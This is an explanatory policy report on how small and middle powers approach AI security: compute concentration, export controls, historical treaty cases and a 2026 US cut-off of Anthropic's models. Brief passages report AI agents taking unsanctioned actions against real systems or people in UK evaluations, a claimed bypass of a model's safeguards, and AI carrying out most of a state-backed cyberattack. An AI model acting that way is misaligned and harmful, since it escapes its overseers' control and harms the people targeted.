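# How small and middle powers have positioned themselves in AI security politics

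## Which states are meant, and what AI security covers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, which write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks without help. The companies that train these models, known as frontier labs, are nearly all American or Chinese. Most governments have no frontier lab on their territory. Their citizens and companies still use the models, and attackers can use the models against their hospitals and power grids, but their officials have little say over how the labs build the models or who may buy them. AI security politics among small and middle powers is about what these governments do in that position.

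Training a frontier model takes compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which AI systems run. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of forty experts, 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025 was in the United States, 15% was in China and 10% was in all other countries together. These shares are based on location, so a data centre that an American company runs abroad counts towards the host country's share. Other governments could therefore probably command less than that 10% in a crisis.

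Model production is nearly as lopsided. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms made 91% of the total, so companies make most decisions about safeguards and who gets access. Further up the supply chain, the panel lists three steps at which a single firm holds 80% or more of the world market, but only one of those firms, the chip designer Nvidia, is American. The others are ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the chips.

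### Small states and middle powers

"Small state" has a rough working definition in UN practice. The Forum of Small States, an informal group of UN members, consists of countries with populations under ten million, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2020). Singapore, Barbados and Cabo Verde founded it in 1992, and the ministry's *Small States* puts its current membership at 108 countries, more than half of the UN's 193 members. Population is a crude measure, since it groups rich city-states with poor islands, but the members tend to share a shortage of people and money for diplomacy. *Small State Foreign Policy* (2018) describes how they compensate by concentrating on the few issues that matter most to them, building coalitions and cultivating a good reputation. A small foreign service can also be nimble, because its diplomats work informally and have more freedom to make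 decisions. Some scholars would drop the category and study the asymmetry between particular states instead.

"Middle power" is an older and more contested term. *The Middle Power Moment* (Patrick, 2026) traces it to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian writer on statecraft, who described a class of states between the great and the small that were strong enough to stand without help. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived the term after the Second World War to claim a role for their countries in the new United Nations. Three tests for what counts as a middle power are in common use.

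The most obvious test of a middle power is material capability, meaning population, economic output and armed forces. Most of the G20 below the United States and China could qualify, but there are no agreed thresholds. A second test is diplomatic behaviour. On this view, a middle power mediates, builds coalitions and supports international law. The model case, as Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* recounts, is the Suez Crisis of 1956, when Canada's foreign minister Lester Pearson designed the first UN peacekeeping force to get Britain and France out of a war they had started. The last test is self-description, and several obvious candidates decline the label. India expects to become a great power, while Brazil prefers to be called a "major" or "emerging" power.

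Scholars still disagree because the tests classify the same countries differently. Russia passes the capability test but fails the behavioural one. The World Economic Forum treats a permanent seat on the UN Security Council as the mark of a great power, which would include Britain and France, yet the Oxford Political Review article that cites this scheme names Britain as the best candidate to lead the middle powers. Patrick leans towards the behavioural test but concedes that it is subjective and may be self-serving. Park (2022) suspects that the discipline's history also contributes to the disagreement, since scholarship on international relations developed largely in the United States, where scholars may have been less interested in a theory of second-tier states than in one of great powers.

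For AI, a definition by position works better than one by rank. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate models as companies create them, but has some leverage over how companies deploy them through its market, regional influence or law-making. A jurisdiction meets the first condition if no developer headquartered there has trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the threshold in California's 2025 frontier AI law. This threshold is only a proxy for capability, and it will become outdated as labs learn to get more out of each operation. They deliberately based the definition on position rather than wealth. Earlier writing on AI had reserved the term for the most advanced economies outside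 the United States and China, which would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria, where some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample are now being drafted.

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, adds intention to the definition by describing middle powers as states that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence how others develop, deploy and govern AI. Together, these definitions describe a middle power in AI as a state outside the United States and China that has no frontier lab under its own control but can affect frontier AI in some field. The line between small and middle powers is blurred. Singapore chairs the Forum of Small States, yet Chatham House lists it beside Japan as a middle power. Both descriptions are right, since the first is based on population and the second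 on weight in AI.

### Hard cases

Britain is hard to classify by where labs have their headquarters. Google DeepMind, one of the leading frontier labs, is based in London, so a literal test would make Britain a frontier state. But Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and an American parent company has to obey American law on what it may release abroad. Britain can regulate what the lab does on British soil, which is more than most countries can do, but it doesn't control who gets what the lab produces. Chatham House now regards the sale as a "major strategic loss", and its *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) counts Britain among the middle powers.

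France and Canada each have a company that trains and releases general-purpose models, Mistral and Cohere, but Schwab and colleagues treat both countries as boundary cases because outside estimates put the two companies below the compute line. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds that Mistral increasingly depends on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for money and customers. South Korea has produced more models, with eight notable ones in 2025 by its science ministry's count, which Brookings cites. The ministry's American and Chinese totals match the UN panel's, which suggests that both counts use the same list. If so, South Korea built eight of the 13 models from outside the United States and China. Brookings still judges the South Korean models weaker than the best American and Chinese systems, so South Korea belongs near the top of the middle powers.

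TSMC gives Taiwan more material weight in AI than almost any country on this list, but Taiwan has no UN seat and most governments do not recognise it as a state. When ten new partners joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and mineral supply chains, around its June 2026 summit, Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The United Arab Emirates owes its place to money and energy. It became the first international partner in Stargate, an American programme of giant data centres, which gave it advanced models and infrastructure that states with far larger populations lack.

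India and Russia rank higher in general than they do in AI. If South Korea did build eight of the 13 models, only five are left for India, Russia, France, Canada and everyone else. India and Russia therefore count as middle powers in this field, whatever they call themselves. Russia's general rank still matters for military AI, because an agreement that leaves out a nuclear power with a Security Council veto is worth much less.

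The European Union is not a state, but it acts like a single middle power when it legislates, and Schwab and colleagues count it as one of their twenty jurisdictions. It is less unified in diplomacy. The EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026 after initial opposition from France, and Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined separately at the same summit.

### Four meanings of AI security

AI security, in the broad sense, is protection against serious harm from AI. Governments use the phrase for at least four different worries.

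The first is misuse, in which people use models to do damage, above all in cyberattacks. The United Nations panel reports that advanced models tested in the spring of 2026 found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. With these models' help, the makers of the Firefox browser issued 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Defenders did that work, but attackers could use the same ability to find flaws to exploit. The panel considers poorer countries more exposed because they rely on foreign software and have less capacity to recover.

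Loss of control is a separate problem because it can happen without a malicious user. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision, may take actions that nobody authorised. The panel says we lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Schwab and colleagues cite cases recorded by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. In ten evaluation runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people nineteen times.

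Military use covers autonomous weapons and the question of whose conditions apply when an army buys a commercial model. An American presidential memorandum of June 2026, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. Few other governments are large enough customers to make such a threat.

Finally, AI security covers loss of access, when a country is cut off from models, chips or cloud services it has come to rely on. This concern was somewhat theoretical until June 2026, when the US government temporarily barred foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) expects harsher restrictions if progress speeds up, because national security agencies will want to limit the spread of models with strong cyber and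 military abilities. The case for such limits applies to allies too, so a middle power that urges labs to restrict access to dangerous models may lose its own access to them.

Open-weight models show the conflict most clearly, because they are excellent insurance against losing access but close to the worst option for preventing misuse. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough compute can run them. The panel notes that the producer of such a model cannot revoke access to it, and that sensitive data can stay in the country. But users can remove the safeguards by further training, and the producer can neither see misuse nor stop it.

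British policy has to address all of these concerns at once. To secure access to AI, the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan promises investment in domestic AI infrastructure, international partnerships and incentives for AI companies to move to Britain. Chatham House credits the plan with prompting more than £14 billion in inward investment commitments. Britain also wants early warning of misuse and loss of control, so it has a testing institute, which needs the cooperation of frontier labs. The UN panel observes that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. A government that is courting these companies for data centres has some reason to regulate them lightly. If it turned to open-weight models to reduce its dependence, it would be backing the kind of model that outsiders find hardest to police. Its armed forces, buying from the same few suppliers,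 would want models that follow instructions, while the testers would want models that refuse dangerous requests. None of these conflicts makes the policy unworkable, but each requires the government to choose which risk to put first.

Most governments seem to put access first. Before the UN's first global meeting on AI governance in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

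### Four routes

Chatham House sorts middle powers' options for "sovereign AI" into four routes: specialise, align, share (or pool) and hedge. It defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. It considers full self-sufficiency out of reach even for the United States and China.

A state specialises by becoming indispensable at one point in the supply chain, as the Netherlands and Taiwan have. This gives it leverage, because it can influence what others do by granting or withholding something they need. But its government must guess which component will matter in ten years, pay for it early, and then keep it. Chatham House cites the sale of DeepMind as a warning and recommends that states give themselves the legal power to block such acquisitions.

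To align, in the diplomatic sense, is to join one great power's arrangements and accept its main terms. (In AI, the word also has a technical meaning, which is making models act as people intend.) The paper's example of aligning from strength is the Emirates, which had capital and energy to bargain with. Alignment brings good technology quickly and at lower cost. It also leaves the junior partner exposed when the senior one changes its policy, and denies it access to whatever the rival bloc controls.

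States that find such dependence unacceptable but are too small to specialise alone can pool money, compute and bargaining power. The EU has gone furthest, with joint supercomputers, shared research programmes and a common AI law. Pooling works when members trust one another and can enforce discipline, which is hard in a large, varied bloc. EU member states still depend overwhelmingly on American companies for cloud services and frontier models.

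Hedging means deliberately keeping ties that offset one another, so that losing any one of them is not ruinous. A country might combine American cloud services with Chinese hardware and use home-built models for sensitive government work. Chatham House thinks hedging suits countries with deep technical expertise and no immediate threat to their existence, such as Japan and Singapore. It is expensive and can make every supplier suspicious.

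The four routes overlap more in practice than in theory. Japan is the paper's example of a hedger, but it was also an early member of Pax Silica, and joining that looks a good deal like alignment. A larger problem is that all four routes are chiefly ways to secure access to AI and control over a country's own use of it. A state could succeed completely at any of them and still have no influence over whether the models it runs are safe, because a lab in California or Hangzhou would have settled that before the models arrived.

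## What would count as shaping the rules

Governments that host AI summits and sign declarations tend to say they are shaping the rules. Checking such a claim requires a definition of influence and a way to find evidence of it. Most of the research on measuring influence is about lobby groups, which, like small states, have to persuade decision-makers they cannot command. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) defines influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. By this definition, an actor had influence if it got something it wanted, at least partly because it wanted it. It is often easy to observe that an actor got what it wanted, so nearly all the difficulty is in showing that its preferences helped cause the outcome.

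### Preference attainment and process tracing

Preference attainment is the simpler of two common research methods. The researcher compares what an actor asked for with the outcome, and treats a small gap between the two as a sign of influence.

A state can get close to the outcome it wanted without having influenced it. In a hypothetical negotiation, governments are deciding how many days before release a frontier lab must give outside testers a new model. The country that hosts the lab wants 20 days, state A asks for 60 and state B asks for 180. They settle on 50, which is 10 days from A's request and 130 from B's, so A looks more successful. But if the result would still have been 50 without A, and only 20 without B, then B caused the entire 30-day increase and A got close to its request by luck.

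A better measure therefore needs a third quantity, *C*, the outcome that would have occurred without the actor. Influence is then |*P* − *C*| − |*P* − *O*|, or how much closer the actor brought the result to its own position. State A scores 10 − 10 = 0, and state B scores 160 − 130 = 30. Nobody can observe *C*, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance from the position a ministry held before lobbying began, and their choice of baseline affects the result. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success differ depending on whether they account for the "reversion point", the outcome if there is no agreement.

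Real studies have the same problem. Dür describes one that scored countries on how close they came to the final text of the 1992 climate convention. The United States scored much lower than the European Union and Japan, and only slightly higher than the oil exporters. Dür suspects that the method penalises actors with extreme positions, even when they have greatly shifted the outcome.

A state's score can overstate its influence through luck, or because the state asked only for what powerful states already accept. If its diplomats learn what Washington will sign and propose only that, they get everything they asked for. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) points out that researchers have paid more attention to groups that lobby than to those that get their way without trying. As a result, there is little evidence on how common such easy wins are.

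Process tracing means following a proposal through successive drafts and decisions. The researcher looks at who proposed it, who had access to the decision-makers, how the decision-makers responded, and what changed between versions. This makes it possible to test rival explanations, but it requires a lot of evidence, and the most important conversations are often private. Missing documents can therefore be mistaken for a lack of influence. Participants' memories don't fill the gap reliably, because lobbyists like to claim credit and decision-makers like to deny that anyone swayed them.

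Dür concludes that preference attainment tends to overestimate influence and process tracing to underestimate it, so it makes sense to use both. Neither method handles defensive work well. A delegation that spends two weeks keeping a bad clause out of a treaty may have accomplished a lot, but that work won't appear in the final text.

### Four questions

The definition and the two methods lead to four questions that can be put to any case:

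1. **Did the state's proposal enter the text?** The evidence is in the drafts. It matters where the words ended up, since a preamble binds nobody, and what negotiators removed along the way.
2. **Did frontier labs, or the states that host them, change their conduct?** A delayed release, an extra round of testing or an amended export licence would count. A speech welcoming the text would not.
3. **Would that have happened anyway?** The best check is what the powerful actors had announced, or were already doing, before the smaller state made its proposal.
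4. **Did it last?** For a young field this can't mean decades. A fair test is whether the change survived a new government, or a new generation of models, that made it costly.

The answers to these questions can differ. A state may put a subject on the agenda without influencing the terms, or write the terms of an agreement that the important actors ignore. Three older cases show how much the answers can differ. In these cases, the second question applies to whoever held the power at the time: nuclear-armed states, armies with landmines, and large emitters of greenhouse gases.

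### Ireland and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's minister for external affairs, proposed at the United Nations that nuclear powers should stop supplying nuclear weapons to other countries, and that other countries should not develop them. His first version was modest, since both promises would be voluntary and last only while nuclear tests were suspended, according to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*. American diplomats still disliked it because the United States was considering ways to share nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. The State Department called the resolution "potentially dangerous" and listed six reasons to oppose it, according to the Irish Independent's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. Aiken withdrew the draft and asked for a vote on one paragraph, which stated that more nuclear-armed countries would make peace harder to keep. It passed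 by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions, mostly from the Western side.

Aiken proposed a new resolution every year. By 1961 he was asking for a permanent international agreement, and the General Assembly approved the request unanimously. The Irish diplomat Seán Ronan described how the delegation won this approval in a confidential report to Dublin, *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1961). The Irish showed their draft in advance to seven governments, including the American, Soviet, British and French. To please the Soviet Union, they moved a reference to inspection from the operative part to the preamble. France could not vote for the text, so the Irish arranged for the committee to adopt it by acclamation, without a vote.

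Ireland also stayed away from NATO's nuclear arrangements. Sweden proposed a competing resolution that year to ask on what terms countries might refuse to host another country's nuclear weapons. Ireland voted for it but declined to co-sponsor it. The resolution passed by 58 votes to 10, with the United States and several allies opposed in committee. The eventual treaty met Ireland's narrower request, but it let American weapons stay in West Germany and left out what Sweden had sought on hosting.

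Ireland does well on the first question. George Bunn, who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States, writes in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that the 1962 American draft was based on the Irish resolution. But Ireland did not write the treaty. Aiken thought the nuclear powers should draft it, and his government stayed out of the detailed talks. Selezneva (2025), in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, concludes that the United States and the Soviet Union together determined the two central articles, which prohibit giving nuclear weapons to others and receiving them.

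Other middle powers had more influence on the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The joint American and Soviet draft of August 1967 had no agreed language on inspections and no article on disarmament. Negotiators added both after months of work with allies and with non-aligned countries such as Mexico, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). Bunn describes the disarmament article as a concession to win the support of states without nuclear weapons. Their support mattered because the treaty could not work if the countries that might build nuclear weapons stayed out.

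The superpowers did change their conduct, but it is hard to credit Ireland with the largest change. The United States gave up its plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews because the Soviet Union objected and there was little enthusiasm in Europe. The Irish resolution had avoided the issue, and Aiken believed its wording left room for NATO's arrangements.

A treaty would probably have come about in some form without Ireland. Selezneva notes that both superpowers had refused to hand over nuclear weapons to other states since the start of the nuclear age, although by the late 1950s each was tempted to make exceptions. Ronan concedes in his own report that Ireland's chances improved in 1961 because both had already mentioned the subject in their disarmament declarations. China's first nuclear test in 1964 would have given them another reason to act. Ireland seems to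 have changed the timing and the shape of the bargain, in which both the nuclear "haves" and the "have-nots" made promises. It was not merely repeating what powerful states wanted to hear, since it had started in 1958 against American opposition.

The treaty came into force in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. American intelligence had warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had reasons to seek nuclear weapons, but only five more went on to build them. Scholars still disagree about how much of this restraint came from the treaty and how much from domestic politics. The disarmament promise, which other countries extracted from the superpowers, has held up worse than the ban on spreading weapons, which suited the superpowers. In May 2026, the members' review conference became the third in a row to end without agreement on a final document, according to the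 Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

### The Mine Ban Treaty

In 1997, Canada and a group of like-minded governments negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. They worked outside the UN's disarmament forum, which requires consensus, and accepted that the United States, Russia and China might not join, and none of the three did. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the mine ban as a model.

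The sponsors could keep the text strong because they didn't need the great powers' consent. It bans the use, production, storage and transfer of these mines, and it had 166 members at its peak, so the answer to the first question is clearly yes.

American conduct was for a long time close to what the Mine Ban Treaty required. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States refused to join, saying it needed mines in Korea. Yet it produced no new ones, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid for more mine clearance than any other country. It transferred none of the banned mines until 2024, when it supplied some to Ukraine.

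The third question has no firm answer here, because the American record has several possible explanations and doesn't prove that a treaty can bind a state that never signed it. The treaty may well have made mines embarrassing to use. But President Clinton had called for a ban before there was a treaty, and later presidents tightened and loosened the policy as they saw fit. An army that has alternatives may also lose little by giving up an indiscriminate weapon.

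Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine tested the durability of the mine ban treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, according to the demining charity MAG. Finland's exit has also taken effect, as Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* reports, and Poland's was due on 20 February 2026. Ukraine tried to suspend its obligations, which the treaty does not allow. In December 2025 the American defence secretary ordered a new policy that removes geographic limits on using mines.

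The mine ban kept all its members for a quarter of a century, and only five of 166 have since left. But those five are neighbours of Russia and among the members with the strongest military reasons to want mines. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture them again. A long membership list can therefore make a treaty look stronger than it is, because many members give up nothing by joining.

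### Small islands and the 1.5°C goal

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), then a coalition of 44 countries, wanted a tighter limit on global warming than 2°C, the usual target at the time. Common Dreams (2015) describes how AOSIS, helped by an alliance with African governments, turned "1.5 to Stay Alive" into a slogan for more than 100 countries. One AOSIS speaker asked the world to keep the temperature rise "well below 1.5 degrees" above pre-industrial levels.

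The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits governments to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The islands got their 1.5°C limit into the text, but with a weaker commitment than the one attached to 2°C. *1.5 To Stay Alive?* (Benjamin and Thomas, 2019) describes a long struggle led by AOSIS and reports that the inclusion of 1.5°C surprised many observers. That surprise is useful evidence on the third question, because people following the talks would have expected 1.5°C if the large emitters had been heading for it on their own. Of the three cases, this is the one whose wording is hardest to explain without the smaller states.

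It helped that the temperature goal mentioned no country or fuel. Climate Analytics (2015) recalls that many delegations wanted the agreement to mention "decarbonisation", but the oil exporters fought that word and almost anything else containing "carbon". It also argues that no one could justify a timetable for cutting emissions without first having a temperature goal, so the goal may have had effects beyond the sentence that stated it.

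Governments have not done enough to meet the goal. The average temperature in 2024 was more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level. One year does not breach the limit, which refers to an average over 20 to 30 years, but the COP Universities Alliance now says a lasting exceedance is imminent. In September 2026 AOSIS still insisted, in *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C*, that governments could not abandon the goal. The wording of the goal has survived, and the islands can hold others to it, but warming will probably exceed the limit, at least for a time.

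### Where AI differs

The biggest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is who owns the dangerous technology. When Washington and Moscow agreed on the nuclear treaty, they made promises about weapons they controlled. Private companies train nearly all frontier models, so an American signature on an AI agreement might change nothing in a lab until Congress or a regulator acted on it. A lab could also change a safeguard because a foreign testing body found a flaw, without any treaty or decision in Washington. The answers to the first two questions are therefore more likely to differ for AI than they were for nuclear weapons, and searching only treaty texts would miss some real influence.

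The nuclear bargain was also easier to design. States that gave up the bomb received help with civilian nuclear power, and inspectors could try to keep that help from being used for weapons. With AI, the same model can serve both defenders and attackers, so a middle power that copied Ireland and asked the leaders in AI not to spread their most dangerous systems could lose its own access to them.

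AI develops too quickly to suit slow persuasion. Aiken's campaign took three years to produce a unanimous resolution, and the treaty came into force nine years after that. Nuclear weapons in 1970 were still recognisably the weapons he had worried about in 1958. AI abilities can change greatly within about a year, as the jump in Firefox's security fixes showed, so a treaty that takes a decade to negotiate may cover systems that are no longer used. This favours rules that officials can update without reopening a treaty, although such rules are also easier to weaken.

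Verification may be the hardest of these problems. It took time to work out even for nuclear weapons, and inspectors found Iraq's hidden weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Bunn describes how inspectors then began testing walls, plants and streams for the physical traces that nuclear work leaves. Anyone with good instruments can measure the planet's temperature. By contrast, a data centre training a dangerous model can look much like one doing ordinary work, and government testers mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Nobody can show that every copy of a published model is gone, whereas a country can destroy its landmines in front of witnesses.

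Outsiders will therefore often be unable to tell whether a lab changed its conduct, or why. A lab may credit a small government's testers for a change it had already planned, because it loses little by doing so, or it may adopt their advice and never mention it. Where there is so little evidence, the answer to the second and third questions is "unknown" rather than "no".

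## Access to chips and models that others can withdraw

A country's dependence on a foreign supplier is determined by how much it would lose if supply stopped and how long it would need to find a replacement. A hospital without power would lose nearly everything, but if it has a generator that starts within seconds, it is not very dependent on the public grid. In AI, both factors differ between chips, cloud computing and finished models, so a government can be fairly safe in one while badly exposed in another.

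A halt in chip exports would do little harm at first, because the chips already in a country's data centres would keep working. The harm would grow over several years as those chips aged and other countries installed faster ones. The main difficulty would be replacing the suppliers, because rivals to Nvidia and TSMC would take many years to build.

Cloud computing means renting someone else's chips over the internet. The provider can cut off the service at once, which stops everything the customer runs on it. A customer that has kept copies of its data and software can probably move to another provider within weeks or months. But most of the other large providers are also American, so moving protects better against a cutoff by one company than against one ordered by the US government.

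Access to finished models can be withdrawn the fastest. Most users reach a frontier model through an API, a connection to the developer's servers that the developer can close in minutes. Users can switch to another model the same day, but they lose any advantage the first model had over it. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, judged in 2026 that no domestically available model matched Anthropic's two strongest and that the gap would not close quickly. Such a gap hardly matters for drafting letters, but it may matter a great deal for finding a flaw in a power grid's software before an attacker does.

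### How American controls reach each layer

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before goods, technology or services go to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the licences for AI chips. It tightened controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022 and later extended them to other countries through which chips might reach China. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so the US government can control a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia.

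In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to bring every other country under one system of export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies received preferential access, countries under American arms embargoes faced near-total restriction, and all others could import computing power only up to a cap (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). An exception for small purchases allowed a customer to receive up to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" a year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is enough for a university but far fewer than the 100,000 chips in the clusters that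 frontier labs use.

The Diffusion Rule also required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models that had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025) warned that a cloud provider could be aiding a violation if a customer trained such a model on its servers and then exported it without a licence.

Companies had until the middle of May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Allies in the middle tier had asked for this change, but it is hard to show that their protests caused it, because American industry had also protested and new governments often drop their predecessors' late initiatives.

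No stable arrangement replaced it. For the next 18 months, Washington relied on its older licensing rules and on bargains with individual governments, such as the United Arab Emirates, which accepted limits on its cooperation with China. In January 2026, the bureau changed how it reviews licence applications for advanced chips.

The present rules took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that they formally rescind most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, and require licences for advanced chips going to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these five present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.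 Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian company would need. The exemption makes it harder for these governments to reduce their dependence on American clouds.

The November rule also addresses a long-standing gap in controls on cloud computing. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had held that remote use of software on a server is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The new rule therefore applies the licence requirement to the chips. A seller needs a licence to send chips anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed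 country. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence.

Singapore first responded that it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the government was studying the rule and would seek "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). In both statements, Singapore accepted the American aim and asked for better treatment under it.

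### The June 2026 cut-off

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of companies and agencies access to its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in their own software. It offered the European Union access in early June after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against dangerous uses, especially in hacking.

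At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including those in the United States and its own employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It was an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential written notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The government can send one without publishing a rule or giving warning.

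Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, Americans included, because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. Businesses that reached the models through large cloud platforms lost them too. The legal duty fell on Anthropic, so a contract with a second cloud provider would not have helped. Woodward and Rogoyski describe work stopping mid-task at companies that had built the models into their daily operations. The European Union lost the access it had been offered only days before. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, so most users lost only the advantage of the best model over the next best.

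The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the order was justified. An official told Axios' *Scoop* that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards and that Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic answered that the technique was narrow and would also work on other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). According to the Miami Herald, a person close to the company told reporters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

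The order's legal basis was weak. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order also applied to Canadians. It also treated access to a model as an export, although a user only sends a prompt and receives an answer, without ever seeing the weights. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls this "a considerable stretch". A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government lifted the order about a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

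On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, all American, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to international partners.

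Allied leaders reacted quickly. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Fortune, 2026). The European Union said the decision showed its need for "technological sovereignty". President Emmanuel Macron, who was hosting the G7 summit that week, welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called its response "strictly nationalist" and pleaded forcefully for access (Newsday, 2026). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he explored a scheme with other leaders and the heads of the labs that would give vetted "trusted partners" access to the best models.

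The G7 meeting produced no agreement on access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says the leaders did not discuss the order, which is hard to reconcile with Macron's account.

Britain had a closer relationship with Anthropic than most countries did. A minister told the House of Lords that the country's AI Security Institute had examined both models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This gave British officials early knowledge of the risks, but British users still lost access when everyone else did. In September, Anthropic reportedly withheld the next version, Mythos 5.1, from the institute before release but gave it to similar American bodies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

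The allies wanted access restored, and it was restored within three weeks, but there is little sign that they brought this about. The exemptions of 26 June came nine days after Macron's plea and went only to American organisations. The official who spoke to Axios had suggested from the start that the lockdown might end within weeks. The order also faced pressure at home, where more than 80 cyber security leaders signed an open letter against it and a member of Congress questioned its legal basis. Private diplomacy may have helped, but the public record can be explained without it.

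### Model access as national defence

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence. They first describe how capable AI has become at cyberattacks. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent against about thirty organisations, and the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model could complete a realistic simulated attack on a company from start to finish. By July, the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, were completing a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six or seven of ten attempts.

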